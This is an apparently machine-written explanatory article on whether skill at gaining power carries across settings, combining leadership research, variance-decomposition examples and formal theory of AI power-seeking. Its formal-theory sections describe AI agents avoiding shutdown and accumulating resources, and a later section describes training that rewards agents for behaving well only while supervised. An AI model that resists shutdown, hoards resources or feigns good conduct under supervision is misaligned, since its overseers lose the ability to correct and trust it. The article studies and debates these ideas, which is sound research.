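# Is skill at acquiring power general across settings? Evidence from people and from trained AI agents

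## What "general skill at acquiring power" means and how it is measured

General skill at acquiring power, if it exists, is an ability that helps a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) agent gain leadership, money or control in many settings, such as committees, companies, elections and markets. Psychologists have argued about the human version for more than a century, mostly in research on leadership. AI researchers took up the question more recently. They test AI agents in negotiation games and simulated businesses, where an agent can finish with far more control than it started with, and want to know whether success in one test predicts success in another.

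Skill at acquiring power could be general or specific to each setting. If it is general, a single ability explains success in every setting, and someone who rises in a trade union would also have risen in a bank or a monastery, given a fair start. If it is specific, union elections, trading and monastery politics each require a different skill, and these skills have little in common except that they all lead to something we call "power".

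Opinion has swung between the two. Zaccaro (2007), in *Trait-Based Perspectives of Leadership*, traces the one-ability view to Francis Galton, who in 1869 attributed leadership to inherited personal qualities. Reviews by Ralph Stogdill in 1948 and Richard Mann in 1959 then persuaded most researchers that someone who leads in one situation may well not lead in another. Textbooks repeated this for decades, until new experiments and reanalyses of the old data revived the trait view in the 1980s. Zaccaro favours the trait view, but argues that expertise is tied to particular settings and that broad traits act indirectly, by affecting how much expertise a person acquires. He adds that the same person can lead in very different situations by behaving differently in each. A leader's changing behaviour is therefore poor evidence against a general ability, because that ability might consist of working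 out what each situation rewards.

A standard formula from educational testing makes the disagreement more exact. Item response theory, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend for use on AI systems, gives the probability of success on a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty. With a = 1, someone whose ability exactly matches the difficulty succeeds half the time, and someone two points above it succeeds about 88 percent of the time. If skill at acquiring power is general, one θ per person will do for every setting. If it is local, each person needs a separate θ for each setting, and knowing one of them is no help in guessing the rest. (Nothing forces the truth to either extreme, of course.)

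### Wanting power, getting it, having it, using it well

Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, through resources, position or influence over others. Scholars have never settled on a definition. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, line up more than twenty and add their own, which is roughly the freedom and the means to impose one's will on others who cannot do the same in return. They object to a popular alternative, control over valued resources, on the ground that plenty of power involves no resources at all. If someone has promised to help a friend and cares too much about her word to break it, the friend has power over her. The broader definition takes in both cases, and it also covers an agent with nobody to dominate, such as a program that gains control of a computer network. (Empowerment, a mathematical relative, measures in bits how much an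 agent's choices can determine its future states.)

A setting is one combination of task, rules and other participants in which someone can gain power. Within any setting, four things are easy to confuse.

Power competence means skill at acquiring power, which is distinct from wanting power, holding it or using it well. In a block of flats whose residents elect a chair to run the building, for example, one resident might stand every spring and always lose. She wants power but has little power competence. Her neighbour once persuaded a bitterly divided meeting to replace the boiler and would probably win if he stood, but he doesn't want the post. The man on the ground floor inherited five of the twelve flats from his aunt, so few votes pass without his consent. He holds power but has never had to show any skill at getting it. The current chair outmanoeuvred two rivals to win the post but has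 let the roof leak for three years.

Leadership researchers distinguish leader emergence from leader effectiveness. A leader emerges when a group with no appointed leader starts to treat someone as one. Effectiveness is how well a group does because of who leads it. Emergence is closer to power competence. Zaccaro suspects that much the same qualities promote both, but he also cites a 1988 comparison by Fred Luthans between managers who were promoted quickly and managers whose units performed well, and he takes it as a hint that different people may do well on the two criteria.

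AI research makes a corresponding distinction between capability and propensity. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), a system has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. It can have the capability with no propensity to use it. Capability evaluations test what a system can do when it tries, so propensity, or inclination, needs separate tests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 propensities, including a "need for power", the tendency to seek personal impact or control. It lists this separately from valuing power, the tendency to treat status and control as desirable ends. An AI system could score high on both and still be very bad at politics. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, 2026) put seven language models in charge of a simulated computer system and counted how often they took more resources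 or autonomy than the job required. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5 percent. These rates measure how often the models tried, not how well they would do if they set out to gain control.

Skill at acquiring power is hard to separate from the inclination to use it because a score usually reflects both. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate. It will probably do badly on persuasion tasks, and an unwary tester would conclude that it cannot persuade. A study of this skill therefore has to give every participant a reason to try.

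### Dominance and prestige

People who try to gain power can do so in more than one way. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes dominance, in which a person gains rank by intimidating others, from prestige, in which others grant rank to someone whose skill or knowledge they respect. Earlier researchers had tended to treat one or the other as the real basis of human hierarchy. The study tested whether both could work in the same group.

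Researchers put 191 students, all strangers to one another, into 36 same-sex groups and gave each group twenty minutes to agree on how useful fifteen objects would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each student had already ranked the objects alone, so the researchers could measure how closely the group's answer matched each private ranking. Afterwards the students rated each other on dominance and prestige, two routes to influence. The two ratings had a correlation of .01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so students rated high on dominance were neither more nor less likely to be rated high on prestige. Both ratings correlated with how influential group members thought a student was (.68 for dominance, .57 for prestige), but each had a correlation of only .17 with the student's influence on the group's actual answer.

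This seems to count against a single general ability, since it suggests at least two separate skills even within one twenty-minute task. But Cheng and colleagues argue that dominance and prestige are strategies anyone can use, not types of person. A schoolteacher may control one pupil through fear and influence another by earning respect. A general ability could then consist of choosing the right strategy for the people involved, which a study of one task cannot detect. The ratings also measured intimidation that had worked, because members reported how afraid they were, so they provide little evidence about people who tried to dominate and failed.

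How well each strategy works seems to depend on the setting, at least for dominance. In *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Participants named the neighbours they found prestigious or dominant, then played games in which they could give money to particular neighbours, take it from them, or pay to reduce what they had. Prestigious people received more gifts and were exploited and punished less. Dominant people also received more gifts and had more friends, but others distrusted them and singled them out for exploitation and punishment, and the researchers judge that dominance did them more harm than good overall. Strangers who meet for twenty minutes have little opportunity to retaliate in this way. According to research cited in *Rebels with a cause*, people also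 favour dominant leaders more under economic uncertainty and when groups compete.

### Three measures

The simplest way to test for a general skill is to score the same individuals in two settings and correlate the results. A high correlation means that those who do well in one setting tend to do well in the other. When scores from many settings all correlate positively, researchers often propose a general factor, a single underlying ability that would account for the pattern. This inference isn't safe, because many small skills, each useful in several settings, would also produce positive correlations.

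With more than two settings, it is easier to split the variance, which means measuring how much of the variation in scores comes from consistent differences between people. This needs a rotation design, an experiment that puts the same people into several groups or tasks in turn. Suppose three people each try to gain control in three settings and score as follows.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Average |
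|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Person B | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Person C | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.33 |

The three people's averages differ from the overall average by 1.67, −0.33 and −1.33. Squaring these differences, adding the squares and multiplying by three, because each average is based on three scores, gives 14. Dividing that by two, the degrees of freedom for three people, gives a mean square of 7.

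The residual is the part of a score that neither the person nor the setting explains. Person A averages 1.67 above the overall mean of 5.33, and setting 1 averages 0.33 below it, so adding the two effects to the mean predicts a score of 5.33 + 1.67 − 0.33 = 6.67 for A in setting 1. The actual score was 8, which leaves a residual of 1.33. The squares of all nine residuals also happen to add up to 14, but they have four degrees of freedom, so the residual variance is 3.5.

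The same residual scatter inflates the mean square of 7 for persons, because luck alone would make three people's averages differ a little. This mean square should equal the residual variance plus three times the true person variance, so the estimated person variance is (7 − 3.5) / 3, or about 1.17. The same calculation for settings gives (1 − 3.5) / 3 = −0.83. A real variance cannot be negative, but an estimate from so few scores can. The usual remedy is to set the negative estimate to zero, as in *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), teaching slides from NCME, an American educational measurement body. The person share is then 1.17 / (1.17 + 0 + 3.5), or 25 percent.

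The person share is closely related to the correlation between settings. In the table, setting 1 correlates at .5 with both setting 2 and setting 3, while settings 2 and 3 correlate at −.5. The average covariance (a covariance is a correlation before rescaling) across the three pairs is 1.17, which equals the person variance. The person share of 25 percent is therefore a kind of average over pairs, and a share that size can occur even when some pairs correlate positively and others negatively.

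Whether 25 percent is a lot depends on whether it describes one setting or an average over several. *Clarifying the Scope of Generalizability Theory for Multifaceted Assessment*, by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, explains the usual coefficient as the ratio of true-score variance to true-score variance plus error. Averaging over more settings shrinks the error. In the table, the ratio is 25 percent for a single setting and 1.17 / (1.17 + 3.5/3), or 50 percent, for a person's average over all three. Both figures describe the same nine scores, so a reader who compares one study's single-setting figure with another's averaged figure will see a disagreement that isn't there.

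Part of the residual may be interaction, meaning that different individuals do well in different settings, and part may be luck. A Council of Europe account of the method explains that the two can't be separated with only one score per cell. Running every person through every setting more than once would separate them. If repeat runs showed that 2.5 of the 3.5 was luck, the interaction would be 1.0 and the person would account for 54 percent of the repeatable variation. If only 0.5 was luck, the figure would be 28 percent. The original table is consistent with both results, even though the first would fit the idea of a single ability fairly well and the second would mostly favour local skills.

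Neither measure shows where a skill came from or whether learning in one setting helps in another. Transfer is the effect of skill or training from one setting on performance in another. It is near if the settings share their structure, as when the chair of a chess club goes on to chair a bridge club, and far if they do not, as when the same person tries to take over a shipping company. A general skill would have to produce far transfer.

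Researchers can directly test whether the skill is general in AI, because they can train an agent in only one setting. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a score for the result, and the training program adjusts it to make actions that led to high scores more likely. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions. Many current agents start from a language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to produce more text. Because the model can only produce text, software called the harness gives it tools, a memory and instructions. The harness repeatedly describes the situation to the model, carries out the action the model writes, and reports the result. Developers can also train these agents by reinforcement learning. The harness affects results, so a fair comparison of two models must use the same one.

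A transfer matrix records what such training does, by scoring agents trained in each setting on every other setting. The numbers below are invented.

| Trained in | Tested in auctions | Tested in an alliance game | Tested in running a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Auctions | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Alliance game | 45 | 75 | 20 |
| Running a shop | 35 | 30 | 70 |

The scores on the diagonal (80, 75, 70) show only that training worked. The other cells measure transfer when compared with the top row, which gives untrained agents' scores. A score of 35 in an unfamiliar setting is impressive only if an untrained agent scores much lower. Here auction training adds 25 points to shopkeeping, which also depends on prices, while shop training adds only 5 points in auctions. Transfer can therefore run mostly one way, which a correlation can't show. It can also be negative. Agents trained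 to form alliances run the shop worse than untrained agents. A general skill would raise all six off-diagonal scores above 30, including those for settings with nothing obvious in common.

### What can distort the figures

People rarely start with equal advantages, which makes it hard to infer skill from success. Cheng and colleagues open with Henry Ford II, a chief executive who reminded subordinates that his name was on the building, as their model of success through dominance. However well he ran Ford, his career is weak evidence about skill at getting to the top, because his grandfather had founded the company. Reputation gives people a similar advantage on a smaller scale. Brand and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, gave a general knowledge quiz to 30 established groups in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands and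 businesses. Members whom others had named as high in status before the quiz, such as a team captain, were rated higher afterwards for both dominance and prestige, but those ratings were unrelated to quiz scores. If status follows people from one task to the next, their results will correlate across tasks even when their skill does not carry over.

The estimate depends just as much on who is in the study. Sturm and Antonakis warn that people who seek power may already differ from others, which makes it hard to separate the effects of power from those existing differences. Studies of power competence have a similar problem, because records of chief executives or generals include only people who reached those positions. In the small table of scores, removing person A, the only one who stood out, makes the estimated person variance for the remaining two negative. The person share then drops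 from 25 percent to zero, even though nobody's skill has changed.

The choice of settings can raise or lower the person share. From the same table, a researcher who used only settings 1 and 3 would report a person share of 46 percent, and one who used only settings 2 and 3 would report zero. Real studies often use a narrow range of settings, which usually makes skill look more general than it is. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* analyzed a test in which candidates deal with a manager's incoming paperwork. Differences between persons made up 53 percent of the variance, and the interaction between persons and the parts of the test made up another 30 percent. That person share is high, but all the parts belonged to the same kind of desk exercise.

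Measurement noise generally makes skill look more specific to one setting than it is. If the true correlation between two settings is .8 but half the variance in each set of scores is luck, the observed correlation will be about .4. Shared bias has the opposite effect, for instance when the same colleagues rate a person in both settings and their first impression influences both ratings. Some measures are also of doubtful validity. In the moon exercise, perceived influence correlated at only .22 with influence on the group's answer, so studies based on ratings and studies based on decisions may be measuring rather different things.

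Studying AI agents avoids some of these difficulties. A researcher can start every run with the same resources, hide the agent's past results from the other players, and repeat each setting hundreds of times to separate interaction from luck. Choosing the settings is as much of a problem as it is with people, and so is choosing which models to compare.

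## Formal theory: why many goals make power useful

Whether skill at acquiring power is general matters most if power is useful for many purposes. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would find the same few things useful, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. Whatever an agent ultimately wants, it will usually do better if it survives, gathers resources and keeps its goals intact. A destroyed robot, for example, can't fetch coffee. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that Omohundro and Bostrom hardly discuss power itself in these texts. But survival, money and information all let an agent do more, and later writers have put power at the centre of the argument.

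### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the idea. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1, so a higher γ gives later rewards more weight. An optimal policy collects the highest possible total of these discounted rewards, written V(s, R) when the agent starts in state s with reward function R.

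The reward function plays the part of a goal. On this account, a state gives an agent power if an optimal agent could do well from there under many different goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

The average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average reward per step.

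Suppose a corridor forks into two rooms. The left room leads only to end state A, while the right room leads to a choice of B, C or D. An agent that enters an end state stays there for good. Let the rewards of A, B, C and D be 0.6, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, with γ at 0.9. From the right room, the best plan is to go to C and collect 0.9 at every later step. The discounted sum is 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), or 8.1, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.9. The same calculation for the left room gives 0.6. So for any single goal, the formula returns the reward of the best end state the agent can reach.

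POWER averages that figure over goals. If each reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the left room has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the right room has 3/4, the average of the highest of three. (The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1).) A very patient agent at the fork heads for the best of the four end states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right with probability 3/4. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about the next room and is equally likely to go either way.

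These numbers depend heavily on the distribution. If every goal rewarded A and nothing else, the left room would have a POWER of 1 and the right room a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and their theorems avoid the problem by shuffling which end state gets which reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The highest reward lands on A in 6 of them and on B, C or D in the other 18. They say an inequality holds for "most" goals if, for every goal, at least as many of its shuffled versions satisfy the inequality as reverse it.

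Turner and colleagues prove that, for most goals, a state has at least as much POWER as another if its options include a relabelled copy of the other's options. Under a further condition on how routes through the world connect, the action that keeps more options open also tends to be optimal. They mainly apply these results to shutdown, which models usually represent as a state with no exit, so a sufficiently patient optimal agent avoids it under most reward functions. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

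Moving to a more powerful state can be a mistake, so none of this is true by definition. In one of their examples, an agent can move to a state that gives access to three end states (POWER 3/4) or to one that gives access to only two of those three (POWER 2/3). With uniformly distributed rewards, moving to the less powerful state is optimal two times in three, because going through the more powerful state is a detour.

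### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real agents are seldom optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker condition called retargetability. Its example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes: a ghost kills Pac-Man, or he survives to eat a cherry or an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a utility-maximising Pac-Man walks into the ghost. If the utilities of death and the cherry are swapped, he goes for the cherry. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers, two favour death and four favour fruit. An agent is retargetable if changing its settings in this way can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one, so an agent that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable.

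An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also meets the condition, since it survives two times in three. It "tends to seek power" in the theorem's sense without understanding anything about the game. The set-up assumes that the agent can bring about whichever outcome it picks, so the theorem can't measure how good any agent is at getting power.

Another gap between these theorems and trained agents is that an agent trained on rewards need not end up wanting them, as Turner and Tadepalli point out in a footnote. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers the goals that would fit an agent's training equally well and differ only over situations it hasn't met. Suppose the agent gets its first chance to avoid shutdown. If a goal favours shutdown, its reward for shutdown can be swapped with its reward for some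 state the agent can revisit. The rewards the agent received in training stay the same, but the new goal favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the swapped reward repeatedly. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, against 1 for a reward it can collect only once. Under the paper's assumptions, the goals that fit the training equally well therefore tend to favour avoiding shutdown.

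Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue less formally that training could strengthen goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would reinforce those goals. This argument is about inclination rather than skill, so an agent trained this way might still be clumsy when it tried to gain control.

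### Useful to have, worth pursuing

Bostrom moved directly from the claim that certain things would help most agents to the claim that most agents would probably pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to that step. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve all sorts of ends, but getting there would take a great deal of time and might well fail, so Gallow is unlikely to try. A robot whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding delays the milk. Even a longer menu of options has costs. It takes more thought, and it can make other people resentful. (The Colombian villagers who singled out dominant neighbours for punishment suggest that this cost is real.)

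Gallow then considers agents with random desires, which favor no outcome in advance. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. The patient agent in the fork example went right three times in four because going right let it choose among B, C and D afterward. If a die picked among them instead, the right branch would be worth the average of the three rewards rather than the highest, and the agent would be as likely to go left as right.

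Gallow accepts that random desires produce some bias towards acts that allow more choices later, leave less to chance, or preserve the agent's present desires. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources, which only sometimes bring more choices.

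Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting method with a thought experiment. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the world, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most goals would favour going there. If agents really would go, the shutdown problem has an easy fix. If they wouldn't, because any sophisticated agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

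It seems more likely that agents wouldn't go, and the same problem also arises outside thought experiments. As an introductory example, Turner and Tadepalli apply their method to the opening move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Four of the five available actions are not "down", so a reward-maximising agent chooses one of those four under most settings. This result is correct, but it has little to do with power in the ordinary sense.

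Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents from shuffled goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a shuffled counterpart with the values swapped. It doesn't follow that this person could easily have become a robber, because neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that their method counts every shuffled goal equally, although AI designers usually try to specify good ones.

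Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers this objection, since they swap rewards only where the change doesn't affect training. Training might still make some of the resulting goals much more likely than others, and Thorstad thinks that systems with a broad understanding of human morality are unlikely to acquire the dangerous ones. Thorstad informally asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave moral reasons. But answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence about what an agent will do when given tools and a task, as the title of *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* implies.

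### No single scale of power

Tarsney, responding to earlier versions of Gallow's and Thorstad's papers, defends a more modest claim. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, trying to maximise expected utility. Its power at any point is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about from there. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position also extends the agent's reach in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome for it. This partly answers Gallow's point about costs, but only when the costs are small enough.

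Few real choices are so clear-cut, since most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Which of two positions is more useful can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost.

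This is a practical problem for studying power competence. To compare scores from different settings, a researcher must decide what counts as power in each, and two reasonable decisions could rank the same agents differently. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a similar difficulty for arguments for instrumental convergence, which need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

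Near-absolute power is an exception, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome with near certainty is well placed whatever it wants. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining such power. The theory may predict much less about a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power can mean giving up a quiet private life. Also, one person's power does not always reduce another's. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

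### Power for an agent with limited skill

The original theorems are about optimal policies, which make the best possible choice in every state. They therefore can't represent differences in competence between agents, or whether competence carries over from one setting to another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this can produce odd results. For example, some policy would have the reader buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

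Two rooms illustrate the problem. In the plain room, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. The trick room has three end states and 10^(10^10) possible actions. One action leads to the first end state, one leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third. With uniform rewards, the trick room has a POWER of 3/4 and the plain room 2/3, so an optimal agent has more power in the trick room. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions. For that agent, the trick room effectively has one end state and a POWER of 1/2, so the plain room gives it more power.

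Turner and colleagues therefore define an adjusted POWER, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal. An agent outside the two rooms has an adjusted POWER of 1/2 before it knows anything about this world. It can gain power purely by learning, without moving. Its adjusted POWER rises to 3/4 once it can find three of the five end states, and to 5/6 once it can find all five.

The adjusted measure combines an agent's position with its ability to use that position. In this example, the ability consists of knowing which two actions do something unusual in the trick room, which is no help anywhere else. General power competence would have to be something more like skill at finding such actions in unfamiliar places. Instrumental convergence explains why agents with very different goals could all use that skill. It doesn't establish whether the skill exists, or whether an agent that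 learned to gain power in one setting would have acquired it.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which is measured in bits, doesn't require a distribution of goals. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between an agent's behaviour and the states that follow:

Empowerment(s) = max over π of I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s)

Here, s is the starting state, Z is the behaviour the agent picks, S₊ is a future state, and π is the set of policies that turns each pick into actions. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the agent picks one of eight equally likely behaviours, and an observer can always work out which one from the end state alone, the mutual information is 3 bits. At the fork, the left room has an empowerment of 0 bits, because every behaviour ends in A, and the right room has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a die chose among B, C and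 D whatever the agent did, the right room would also have 0 bits, even though all three end states remained possible.

Turner and colleagues prefer their own measure to empowerment, which is traditionally calculated over a fixed number of steps ahead. In one of their examples, the result depends on whether that number is odd or even. Researchers using empowerment must also decide which features of the world count. An agent could score very well by controlling something trivial, such as the exact angle of one of its joints.

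In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (October 2026), Ji, Lin and colleagues trained agents to increase their empowerment in much larger environments than most earlier work had used. One of the method's two policies, the skill policy, receives a random code and learns to act in a way that reveals it. A separate program, the classifier, tries to identify the code from where the agent started and where it was later. If the classifier can reliably tell many codes apart, the agent must have many distinguishable futures open to it from that starting point, so the classifier's success provides an estimate of empowerment, in theory a lower bound.

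The other policy, here called the positioning policy, receives this estimate as its reward, so it learns to move to places from which the skill policy can do many different things. In each episode, the positioning policy acts for 100 steps, then the skill policy acts for 300 steps in most environments and up to 900 in Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game. Neither policy receives a reward for winning games or completing tasks.

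| Environment | What counted towards empowerment | What the agent learned to do | Steps per training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a simulated ant in a walled arena) | All 42 features of the state, such as joint angles and position | Walk to the middle of the arena, then set off in different directions | 500 million |
| AntSoccer (the same ant and arena) | The position of a ball | Walk up to the ball, then kick it in different directions | 500 million |
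| BuilderBench (a robot gripper with three blocks) | The positions of the blocks | Move in behind the blocks, then knock them in different directions | 100 million |
| Crafter | The contents of the agent's inventory | Gather materials, make tools, build shelters and fight enemies | 2 billion |

In Crafter, agents trained without outside rewards typically unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method of this kind. They collected wood, built a crafting table and used it to make other tools. Early in training, when enemies appeared at night, they built "houses" out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting. Ji and colleagues show house building and similar changes to the environment in episodes from all five training runs, so a fluke is unlikely,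 but because the episodes were selected, we can't tell how often it happened.

Agents that did well in the game didn't always have high estimated empowerment. One variant of the method unlocked more than nine achievements, but its scores no longer gave a valid lower bound on empowerment. Another did well while its empowerment estimate collapsed. So the achievement count is at best a rough guide to how well these agents increased their control over the future.

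Ji and colleagues trained new agents in each environment. The training settings differed between environments, and Crafter used a different learning algorithm from the other three. A policy trained in Ant couldn't operate in Crafter without modification, because it produces continuous movements of the ant's joints, while Crafter takes one of 17 separate commands. Transfer would have been easier to test between Ant and AntSoccer, which share a body and an arena, but the researchers compared training methods within each environment and didn't move policies between them. Their closest test of transfer was evaluating the Crafter agents in 128 newly generated worlds, which is near transfer because the rules stayed the same.

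The objective is therefore general, because the same instruction to increase empowerment produced sensible behaviour in four environments, but the results don't show that any learned policy is general. The researchers also chose what counted as control in each environment, and the resulting behaviours have little in common. Walking to the middle of an arena requires quite different abilities from making a pickaxe. None of the environments included rivals to bargain with or voters to win over, so the agents gained control only over objects and space.

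## Who becomes the leader when groups and tasks change

Rotation designs directly test whether people carry a skill at gaining power from one group to the next. Psychologists who used them disagreed about the results, and in one case drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

### The case for the situation

Ralph Stogdill's 1948 review drew on more than 124 studies from 1904 to 1947, according to Tallinn University's *Research on Leadership Traits*. Leaders differed slightly from the rest of their groups in traits including intelligence, initiative, persistence and self-confidence. The University of Kentucky's textbook chapter *Leadership* reports that the correlations between traits and leadership were rarely above .25. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other can predict, so even a trait with a correlation of .25 predicted only about 6 percent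 of the variation in who led.

Stogdill's doubt that leadership carries over from one situation to another doesn't follow from a survey of traits. A woman might take charge of every group she joined because of something the questionnaires of the 1930s didn't measure, and every trait they did measure would still correlate weakly with leadership.

Richard Mann's 1959 review emphasized negative findings, which hid a mostly positive pattern in its statistically significant results. Smith (1995), in *A New Approach to the Study of Emergent Leadership*, describes a 1986 reexamination by Lord, De Vader and Alliger. Among the significant results, 99 percent of those for intelligence were positive, as were 92 percent for masculinity and 71 percent for dominance. In their own pooled analysis, intelligence correlated at .38 with ratings of leadership. They also complained that textbooks cited both reviews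 as evidence about how well leaders perform, when the reviews were about who emerges as leader.

Experiments that gave the same people new tasks seemed to support Stogdill more directly. In 1949 Carter and Nixon had high school students work in pairs on three tasks: plotting data on a graph, a clerical job of sorting cards and proofreading, and building a scaffold. Observers judged who led, and the researchers counted suggestions and initiatives on tape recordings. According to the University of Kentucky, leadership on the graph correlated at .48 with leadership on the clerical job but only at .18 with leadership on the scaffold. The clerical job and the scaffold correlated at .38. School administrators had rated the same students beforehand, and their ratings correlated at .90 across the three tasks. The administrators evidently relied on a general impression of each student, which can easily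 create consistency that isn't in the behaviour.

The pairs stayed together throughout, so whoever led the first task could have kept the lead out of habit. That makes the low figure for the graph and the scaffold more striking.

In 1962, Dean Barnlund varied both the tasks and the group members. He assigned 25 people at random to groups that solved six kinds of problem: motor, artistic, mathematical, literary, social and spatial. After each stage, the members nominated leaders for another round of similar work. Barnlund used their judgments to give each person a status score for each kind of task. He then correlated the scores and concluded that leadership depended on the situation, including the task and the other members.

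### One data set, two conclusions

In 1983 David Kenny and Stephen Zaccaro reanalysed Barnlund's data and estimated that differences between people accounted for 49 to 82 percent of the variance in leadership. Smith explains that they chose this experiment because it changed both the task and the group members, which made it the most stringent test available.

People can read the same scores in opposite ways partly because they interpret correlations differently. If scores on two tasks correlate at .5 and are equally noisy, the person share is 50 percent, because it equals the correlation itself. Squaring the correlation instead gives 25 percent, which looks like thin evidence for a general ability. Under the same assumption of equal noise, even Carter and Nixon's correlations, which average about .35, imply a person share of about 35 percent.

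Changing the membership adds a complication, because someone's standing in a group depends on who else is there. Imagine a woman whose general talent for leading is 7 out of 10. With colleagues at 8 and 9 she comes last of three, and with colleagues at 4 and 5 she comes first, although nothing about her has changed. Kenny and Zaccaro used the Social Relations Model, a method that Kenny had developed for people who rate one another. In simplified form, it treats each rating as a sum:

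A's rating of B = group average + A's generosity as a rater + B's general standing + A's particular view of B + error

The person share is the variance of the "general standing" term divided by the total variance. Separating the terms keeps the effects of harsh raters and private friendships from being mistaken for inconsistency in the leader.

Barnlund and his critics were also asking different questions. He asked whether status changed when the task and the other group members changed, which it did, while they asked how much of it stayed the same. Both can be right, because rankings can change a lot even when the person share is high. If scores follow a normal distribution, a person share of 49 percent means that two people picked at random will swap rank order about one time in three when the setting changes. At 82 percent, they will swap about one time in five.

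Barnlund's sample was also small, at 25 people, and reanalysis couldn't fix that. A correlation of .5 in a sample that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .13 to .75, so the correlation between any two tasks could easily be much too high or too low.

### New groups and new tasks

Zaccaro, Roseanne Foti and Kenny therefore ran their own experiment in 1991, again changing both the task and the membership. They also found that the same people tended to emerge as leaders. Smith argued that researchers no longer needed rotation designs to demonstrate this consistency, but others at the same university, Virginia Tech, kept using several tasks.

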